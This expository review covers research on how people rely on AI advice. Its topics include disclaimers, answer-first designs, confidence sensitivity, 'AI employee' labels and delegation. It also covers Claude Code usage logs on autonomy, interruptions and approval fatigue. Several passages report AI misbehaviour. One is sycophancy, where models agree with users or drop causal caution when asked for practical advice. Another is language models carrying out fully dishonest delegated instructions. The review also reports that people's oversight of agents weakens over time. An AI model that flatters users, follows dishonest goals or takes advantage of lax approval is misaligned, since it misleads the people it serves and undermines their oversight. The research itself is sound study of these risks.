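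*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measures how well people distinguish good advice from bad by dividing the share of good advice they follow by the share of bad advice they follow. A ratio of 1 means that they don't distinguish between the two. The ratio tends to be higher for people who follow little advice, so it has to be read alongside the two shares. Someone who follows 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice gets a ratio of 2, while someone who follows 80% and 50% gets 1.6, although the second person will do better if most of the advice is good.

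Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in jars from two photographs. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly made good or bad, and then answered again. A quarter saw plain advice, and the rest saw advice with one of three remedies applied.

| How the advice appeared | Good advice followed (logic) | Bad advice followed (logic) | Good advice followed (jars) | Bad advice followed (jars) |
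|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards the AI's number.

### Warnings

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, meant to prompt people to check their answers. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a notice in a randomised trial of 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had rejected. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

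The title claims slightly more than the trial can support. The researchers had made the cases ambiguous, so there was no clearly wrong advice to resist, and students followed the AI only about one time in six, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The result is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them.

The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested, a line asking people to verify the information, did better on the logic questions. It raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, the only significant improvement from any of the three remedies. But the p-value was 0.04, and the researchers compared the ratio twelve times, using three definitions of "following" for the jars, so one such result could easily be luck. They also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

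General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. A warning about where a particular system fails, for instance on figures taken from tables, seems more promising. The review reports an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI fails helped people find its errors in three fields. The drawback is that somebody has to find out where the system fails, and do it again after each update.

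Longer training in AI doesn't fully protect people from misplaced trust either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult GPT-4o about six invented cases. Those whose GPT-4o suggestions contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who got error-free suggestions. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

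### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's estimate first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found this among pathology experts whether or not the AI was accurate, and more of it under time pressure. People who write down their own answer first have something to compare the AI's answer with.

In the standard test of this idea, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people followed it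 48% of the time with a forcing design and 64% without one, and they found the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

Overall, forcing made no real difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), so people must have lost about as much where the AI was right as they gained where it was wrong. These averages imply that they did roughly five percentage points worse on the questions the AI got right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than simply waiting.

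Newer tests are not much more encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing designs reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning, Chen and their collaborators had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's own. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% using conventional resources, so the scores show no benefit from having clinicians answer first.

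Studies that report RAIR and RSR also bear on this remedy, because everyone in them answers first. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Answering first may help, but it clearly leaves plenty of over-reliance.

Having people write down their own answer first may also add under-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after allowing for whether the AI was right. This matters if writing an answer down makes people more confident in it, but the analysis of 27 people didn't test that. Implying the answer instead of stating it, another way to make people think, had a clearer drawback. In the jar task in Bo and colleagues'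 experiment, people given this kind of advice took nearly twice as long over it, relative to their first attempt, and followed good and bad advice equally rarely.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users also tend to find the strictest designs the most frustrating. If the analyst had to write eight pages before reading the AI's eight, there would be no point in using it. She could instead take five minutes to note the vacancy rate she expects and the risks the report should mention, which would give her a chance of noticing a missing paragraph.

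### Explanations

AI explanations often persuade people to accept a conclusion, though they are meant to help people judge both the conclusion and the reasoning behind it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers and ask fewer follow-up questions. People over-relied on the model less when its answers came with sources or when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself.

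Explanations can even do more harm than good. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while the correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. Experienced doctors might do better, since novices are probably the least able to find the flaw in a plausible explanation.

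The maze experiments suggested that explanations help when they make checking easier than doing the task unaided. In line with this, *AI Watchdog* reports that users could verify and correct a data analysis better when the system split it into editable steps and assumptions. It also cites an experiment in which showing part of a solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing all of it worked better. An analyst who reads that vacancy rose "because tenants are moving to newer buildings" can't tell from this whether the rate is right. If the system gives her the vacant floor space, the total floor space and the row of the table they came from, she can check the figure in a minute.

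### Confidence in words and numbers

An AI could also indicate which of its answers are doubtful, either in words, with a percentage, or by marking passages. Steyvers and colleagues, as described by Blanchard and colleagues, found that people's confidence came closer to a model's real accuracy when its explanations were worded to match its internal confidence. Bo and colleagues had less success with colouring words that the model had given a low probability. On the logic questions, people followed less bad advice but apparently less good advice too. The colours may have pointed readers to the wrong places, because a model can give a particular word a low probability even when its confidence in the claim is high.

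A confidence figure can be good in two quite different ways. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the average hit rate, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Sensitivity means that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. (Lee and See drew much the same distinction, between calibration and resolution, for a person's trust in a machine.)

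Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 66 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 66%. The second gives 60 answers a confidence of 93%, and 56 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 25%, and 10 of them are right. Both assistants are well calibrated, but only the second is sensitive.

Suppose a user has time to check 40 answers, and her checks never fail. With the first assistant she can only choose at random, so she finds about 14 of the 34 errors (40 × 0.34) and ends up with about 80 right answers. With the second, which is equally accurate, she checks the 40 doubtful answers, finds 30 errors and ends up with 96 right answers.

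*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measures sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Counting ties as half, the second assistant scores about 0.87. Developers can often correct poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the numbers, for instance reporting 70% wherever the model produces 90%. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't improve sensitivity. Improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

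Li and Steyvers tested whether people can use sensitivity. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. Participants answered, saw an AI adviser's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer. Each person worked with one of five advisers for 100 rounds.

| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
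|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the least sensitive adviser, people did about as well as if they had copied it every time. With the most sensitive of the 66% advisers, they did 12 points better than copying it would have done, which is synergy. The most surprising result, in the last row, is that an adviser no more accurate than the people it advised helped them more than three advisers that were 11 points more accurate.

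Arithmetic helps explain this. If confidence revealed perfectly when the adviser was right, a person could copy its answer in those cases and use their own otherwise. With an adviser that is right 55% of the time, someone who is right 57% of the time, including on the questions the adviser gets wrong, would score 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or about 81%. The participants came close to that. Sensitivity stops mattering when a person has nothing to contribute, because they can't correct the adviser's mistakes and should follow the most accurate adviser.

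Office work is less favourable than Li and Steyvers's experiment, which revealed the correct answer after every round, so participants could learn how far to trust the adviser's confidence. Checks also fail, and people may be poor at exactly the questions on which the AI is unsure. This happened in the radiology experiment, where uncertain estimates made doctors less accurate. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran that experiment, proposed using the AI's confidence to divide up the cases instead. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure themselves.

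### Flattery and yielding

The remedies so far treat the AI's answer as fixed, but a chatbot's answer can depend on what the user seems to want. Researchers call this sycophancy, which includes flattery and agreeing with a user who is wrong. Okumura (2026) reports in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that Sharma and colleagues found it in several leading models and traced part of it to training. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their expectations, and developers use such ratings to train models.

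Sycophancy can undermine the remedy of having people answer before they consult the AI. If the analyst types "I make the vacancy rate 9%, is that right?", the AI may repeat her answer and add reasons for it. She would do better to ask for the rate without giving her estimate.

Chatbots can also build on a false detail even when the user shows no sign of caring about it. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* describes a 2025 study that put one invented detail, such as a non-existent disease, into each of 300 medical queries. One chatbot described the invented "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever and neck stiffness. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt sharply reduced such answers. For this kind of error, at least, a warning in the prompt may therefore be more useful than a warning to the user.

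Developers have published instructions to their models that address some causes of misplaced trust. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, released in January 2026, tells Claude not to flatter users, encourage reliance that isn't in their interest, or undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, also opposes flattery, discourages emotional reliance on the assistant, and forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown.

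Okumura offers partial evidence on whether models follow such instructions in ordinary office work. He gave four models from 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each containing a correlation that didn't establish a cause. For example, a company might find that departments using more AI perform better, when successful departments could simply have had more money to spend on it. The models withheld a causal judgement and explained why in 92% to 100% of trials when asked to assess the evidence academically, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice on the same evidence. When they were asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, one response in 200 kept the caution.

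A follow-up asking the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases, so they could evidently recognise the problem. The follow-up is easy to send, but it helps only a user who already suspects that causation is the weak point. Caution was the right response in every scenario, so a model that hedged about everything would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show how well the models distinguish weak evidence from strong. Still, a manager who asks an AI to justify a plan gets a less cautious answer than a student who asks for a critique, and is probably more likely to act on it.

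### Admitting ignorance and asking questions

An AI that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong gives people fewer errors to catch. It may also change how they treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it, and told them about the policy. The AI withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was always sound, so any difference in how people treated the advice came from experiencing a selective adviser and not from better advice.

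People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI was selective, while those who didn't tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. Self-rated experts have to weigh each recommendation against their own opinion, and they accepted less and less advice over time when the AI gave it constantly. A less confident user who gets no advice has to make a hard decision without help. Selective advice could therefore reduce under-reliance among professionals, but the experiment included no bad advice, so it doesn't show whether they would also accept more bad advice.

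*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people become less careful when an AI assistant asks questions before answering, although this seems a safer habit because it reduces the chance that the AI will misunderstand the task. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, each with firm requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Each person received three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. In the smart-lock task, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it personally, then recommend a lock that suited the answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

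After answering questions, people spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the assistant's response, compared with 81 seconds without questions. They accepted 52% of faulty responses unchanged, up from 39%, and 76% of correct ones, up from 61%. Acceptance rose by a similar amount for both, so people had become less critical but no better at telling faulty responses from correct ones. Their ratings of general trust in the assistant didn't change.

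Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The assistant could use the preferences it learned from its questions, while people who got no questions received options that the researchers had picked at random, and might have wanted changes for that reason alone. But these differences don't readily explain why people who did answer questions accepted 60% of the answers with an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Having told the assistant what they wanted, they seem to have assumed that it had met the requirement as well.

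Zheng and colleagues chose broken requirements because other errors were too hard for participants to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a fact that contradicted the assistant's sources. In the main experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI.

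## Experiments on blame and checking

A manager may check a draft less carefully if he thinks of its mistakes as somebody else's. Researchers can test this by giving people identical drafts and changing only the description of the author. The errors are then equally easy to find, so any reliable difference in checking must come from the description.

### The same drafts from a tool and an "employee"

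Some companies now give an AI agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows.

About a week later, the researchers gave managers from this group 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. HR managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budgets. A third of the managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another third read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them and appeared on the organisation chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee. The analysis covers the 813 managers who took part and passed an attention check.

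Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. The researchers expected most managers to ask if doing so had no consequences, so they also included a version in which managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

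On average, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But it seemed to matter a great deal to managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts. The March 2026 version of the paper gives these figures:

| Outcome | All managers, "AI tool" | All managers, change with "AI employee" | Managers with AI on the chart, "AI tool" | Managers with AI on the chart, change with "AI employee" |
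|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for further review (with stakes) | 46% | +2.2 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Accountability given to oneself | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14% | +3.1 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

The same version reports a 16% loss of accuracy, measured by a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that marked real errors. A blog post by Heil (2026), also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, reports from a newer version that managers with AI on the chart caught 17% fewer errors. The other results are unchanged, with 44% more requests for further review and about nine points less accountability for the manager.

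Press reports have tended to leave out the average. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors, and *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also presents the result as if it applied to managers in general.

### How far to trust the subgroup

The average result is more reliable than the subgroup result. It is precise enough that a loss of more than about four percentage points in errors caught is unlikely. The subgroup is much smaller, and if 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts, only about 60 of them saw each label.

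Wiles and colleagues didn't design the experiment around managers with AI on the chart. According to their trial registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), they balanced the three labels by field, by how often managers reviewed work and by how often they used AI, but not by whether AI was on the chart. Heil adds that the comparison between managers with and without AI on the chart was not the primary one they had registered. They also measured more than a dozen outcomes, so one or two differences could easily appear by chance. The gap between the two groups has a p-value of about 0.03 for errors caught and 0.06 for the accountability managers assigned to themselves. For further review, the p-value is about 0.004, which is harder to attribute to chance.

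Wiles and colleagues suggest that people take the label seriously only where their organisation already does. This is plausible, and two results support it. Managers with AI on the chart did not check drafts any worse when they thought a human employee had written them, so the word "employee" alone can't explain the drop. Dividing managers by daily AI use, company size or industry also did not produce the same pattern.

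However, the researchers randomised only the label, not whether an organisation had AI on its chart. Organisations that did were larger and keener on AI than the rest, and their respondents were more often middle managers, so the experiment can't show that adding an agent to a chart makes people careless. The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, and a manager might reasonably expect less trouble from an agent that had lasted that long. A new experiment that recruited only from organisations with AI on the chart could settle much of this. The rise in requests for further review seems the result most likely to replicate.

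The label also may not bring the benefit companies want. Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers hoped it would make staff more willing to accept AI, but in the experiment it didn't make managers any keener to adopt AI tools.

### Blaming a system that cannot be punished

Wiles and colleagues attribute the subgroup result to an "accountability wedge", a gap between who seems responsible and who can be held responsible. A company can discipline or retrain a human employee but not an AI agent, so if managers feel that the agent is responsible, nobody may have a strong reason to get the work right. One manager told the researchers that after an AI's mistake "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes another company, where the AI agent is named Kevin and staff explain errors by saying that "Kevin made a mistake".

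In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares calling an AI agent an employee to calling a spreadsheet Steve. People usually blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but if it had a name, they might start to blame Steve. She adds that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. That second explanation is about trust more than blame, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager keeps formal authority while real authority moves to the agent.

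Managers divided up the accountability after they had finished checking. Some may have checked less because they felt less responsible, but others may have checked badly first and then shared out the blame. The shift in accountability was also only partial, since managers with AI on the chart still gave themselves about 42 points under the "AI employee" label, compared with about 27 for the AI.

Heil reports that the newer version of the paper calls the combination of weaker checking and more requests for review a "hot potato" effect. A request creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone, which may reduce the blame for any remaining errors. But asking for help is also sensible for someone who has missed most of the errors. In the March version, the label raised the share of managers with AI on the chart who made the right choice under the ticket rule by about 17 percentage points.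 They had not necessarily become better judges of their own work, because they caught only about 30% of the errors on average, so asking was usually right.

The researchers did not observe the second reviewers, so we don't know whether passing the work on does any harm. With the "AI tool" label, managers with AI on the chart caught 37% of the errors, and half of them asked for another review. With the "AI employee" label, they caught 30%, and 72% asked. Suppose that requests are unrelated to how many errors a manager missed, and that second reviewers find 37% of the errors that reach them. About 49% of the errors are then caught under either label, and the only effect of the "AI employee" label is to take up more of the second reviewers' time. If second reviewers find fewer, perhaps because they assume that the manager has already looked, the "AI employee" label also lets more errors through.

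### Cheating through vague instructions

Handing work to an AI can also create moral distance, which makes it easier for people to benefit from something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Suppose the analyst at the pension fund earns a bonus if a building's valuation is high. She might tell an AI agent to "get the best valuation you can" and not ask how it did so, even if she would never type a false rent into the spreadsheet herself.

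In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. Some people had to specify what the machine should do, while others could set it a general goal or choose examples for it to learn from. People asked for more cheating when they could use goals or examples, which let them get a dishonest result without spelling it out.

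The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that dishonesty increased whether people chose to delegate or had to. If it had increased only when delegation was voluntary, the reason might have been that dishonest people were more likely to delegate, rather than that delegating made people more dishonest.

When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. The clearer difference was that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A boss can keep a moral distance from cheating by delegating to a human subordinate too, but the subordinate may refuse, or may ask which rent to change and so force the boss to name it. The language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may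 refuse more often.

The usual explanation is that delegation spreads responsibility. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* cites earlier research in which people felt less guilty about unethical behaviour they had delegated. Köbis and colleagues' main result is about what people asked for, and reduced guilt is one explanation for it. Another is that a vague goal gives people an excuse if somebody finds out.

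These experiments add a motive for not checking that was absent from the study of AI employees. The managers in that study gained nothing from an uncaught error, so at worst they were careless. An analyst with a bonus at stake may prefer not to know how the AI reached its figure, because checking would remove her excuse. An employer who wants honest valuations should therefore look at the instructions given to the AI as well as the result. A vague goal can produce a misleading result even without a dishonest motive, since the models that Okumura tested mostly dropped their caution about weak evidence when someone asked for practical advice.

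Other people may do little to discourage delegation. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment in which people were about as generous towards someone who had chosen to let a language model decide for them as towards someone who had been assigned the model at random (0.53 against 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour). Participants also generally considered open delegation appropriate.

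### Feeling less responsible for one's own writing

People who write with AI may feel less responsible for a text even when nobody calls the AI an employee. In *Generative Ai In Knowledge Work*, Mayer, Schlögl and Castello (2026) had knowledge workers complete a writing task with and without generative AI, then rate their confidence in the result and their responsibility for it. The researchers tested whether using AI inflated the workers' confidence, an effect they call the illusion of expertise, and weakened their sense of responsibility.

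The researchers report significant differences between the two conditions, but the result is preliminary because this was a pre-study for a larger experiment. Self-ratings also need something to compare them with. Confidence is inflated only if it rises by more than the quality of the text, and an AI-assisted text may be better. Feeling less responsible may likewise be accurate if the AI wrote most of the sentences. It becomes a problem if the writer then checks less, because the writer still has to answer for the text.

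If both effects are real, they could make each other worse. A writer who is too confident sees little need to check, and feeling less responsible gives them even less reason to. Telling writers how often the AI is wrong might correct their overconfidence, but it would not change who they think is responsible for a mistake.

### Accountability as a remedy

Wiles advises in HCAMag that every AI agent should have a named owner who answers for what it does wrong. Work by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock, cited by Wiles and colleagues, gives some reason to expect this to help. It found that people put more effort into examining information when they expect others to evaluate their judgements. But the experiment on AI employees did not test whether naming an owner improves checking.

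A fair test must distinguish better checking from mere caution. Suppose a draft contains 100 statements, ten of them wrong, and a manager flags six statements, of which four are wrong. His director then tells him he will have to justify his review to the committee. If this only makes him nervous and he flags another 30 statements at random, he will probably catch about two more errors and question 28 correct statements. A director who counts only the errors caught would see a rise from four to six and wrongly conclude that accountability had improved the manager's checking.

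By this standard, the "AI employee" label did more than make the managers with AI on the chart less cautious. They caught fewer errors, and the share of their flags that marked real errors also seemed to fall, from 70% to about 62%. A remedy would therefore have to improve their attention, because making them more willing to object would restore only the number of flags.

The tickets are a small test of how consequences affect people's decisions. When a further review carried no penalty, 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for one, compared with 45% when they could lose tickets for an unnecessary request. The stakes clearly changed what people did, but only 58% of managers made the choice that the ticket rule rewarded, which is not much better than chance. Many seem not to have known how much they had missed. Stakes helped more in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues,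 where people could check a route by following it.

In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, a 2025 experiment, people reported the result of a die roll and could earn more by exaggerating it, but an auditor might catch and penalise them. The researchers varied whether the auditor was a person or a machine, and whether the rules for detecting lies were clear. Overall, dishonesty did not differ between human and machine auditors, but when a machine applied unclear rules, people were more likely either to be completely honest or to lie as much as possible. The experiment tested honesty rather than careful reading, so its results are only suggestive for office work, but a firm that plans to audit its reviewers with software may benefit from telling them exactly what the software looks for.

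None of these experiments made people justify both the AI output they accepted and the output they rejected. This could determine whether accountability improves checking or only makes people more cautious. If the manager at the pension fund has to answer only for errors in the forecasts he passes on, he is safest deleting every forecast he feels unsure about. Having to explain his deletions as well would give him a reason to find out which forecasts are right.

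## Usage records from AI systems in real work

Usage records are logs of people's own work with an AI system. They show what users typed, what the system answered, which actions it took, and which of those actions users approved or stopped. Counting how often users accept, question or interrupt the system is easier than judging whether they were right to do so.

### How a model classifies conversations

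Companies use language models to read users' conversations because there are hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to read, and many users would object to people reading them. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and drops groups with too few conversations or users. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another model checks the summaries for personal details. Researchers see the groups but not the conversations. This protection is not absolute, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries.

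Researchers can measure a specific feature of conversations by having a model answer the same question about each one. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) uses this method to rate how much autonomy users gave Claude and how successful Claude was. The model sometimes answers wrongly, which matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose users check a fact in 5% of conversations, and the model detects 80% of those but also reports a check in 4% of the others. The measured rate will be 7.8%, and almost half of the reported checks will be false.

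### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent that reads files, writes programs and runs commands for the user. About 235,000 people took part in these sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

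This resembles the division between a manager and a competent member of staff, but a count gives every decision the same weight. If the pension-fund analyst asks an agent for vacancy rates by city, she has made the planning decision. The agent then decides which of two spreadsheets to read. The wrong one would ruin the table, and she may not know there was a choice. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, so such decisions accumulate quickly. Where Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it took about sixteen actions per prompt.

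Anthropic also had a model rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had got what they wanted and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. It counted as having hit trouble if it contained errors, failed tests or similar signs of failure.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
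|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and users in the same broad type of occupation. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%, which suggests that knowing the task matters more than being a programmer. One of Anthropic's examples is an accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce, and notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case.

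The low rates of verified success don't mean that most sessions failed, because a user who copies a good memo into an email without comment leaves no firm evidence of success. The gap between novices and others may come partly from the scoring. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, so somebody who asks for tests looks more expert and is also more likely to leave passing tests in the transcript. The gap is proportionally much smaller for partial success, which doesn't require such evidence. Even so, when a session goes smoothly, the model may credit the user with knowledge that the agent supplied.

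### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one prompt and the work that follows it.

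Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change in how they supervise the agent. New users who approve every step can reject a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

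A less flattering reading is that people become complacent and stop looking because the agent has usually been right. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight and says that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. People gave Claude missing technical context or corrected it in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares hold for experienced users, they correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns.

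The two trends alone don't establish either reading. Interrupting 9% of turns could be excellent supervision if the agent goes wrong in a tenth of them, but if it goes wrong in a third, most errors continue uninterrupted at least until the turn ends. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, since those who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it by then. The same problem affects a finding from Anthropic's February 2026 data, reported by The Decoder, that people get better results the longer they use Claude.

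*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from outside the company, drawn from almost 18,000 coding sessions by open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they corrected it, rejected the result or reported a failure. A study that counts only interruptions will therefore miss most of the supervision.

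Users objected about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they finally saved to the project as in sessions where they wrote some of it themselves. This counts against simple complacency. But they also kept more of the agent's code, 65% compared with 56%, which Baumann and colleagues point out could mean better output or less scrutiny. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per thousand lines in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code, and 0.15 where the user and the agent both wrote code. Less scrutiny seems the likelier explanation for that difference, although the projects may also have differed. A security flaw doesn't usually stop a program from working, so a user can object to every visible failure and still miss the flaw.

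### Approval fatigue

People who get too many permission prompts may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts for single actions. This rate does not by itself show that users were careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

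To find out whether people read the prompts, researchers need a prompt with a known right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

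Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five testers in six approved a dangerous command near the beginning. Most of them seem to have been clicking through the prompts from the start. They were working in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with a real customer database. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall either, because the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published these figures while announcing that an automated check would replace most of the prompts.

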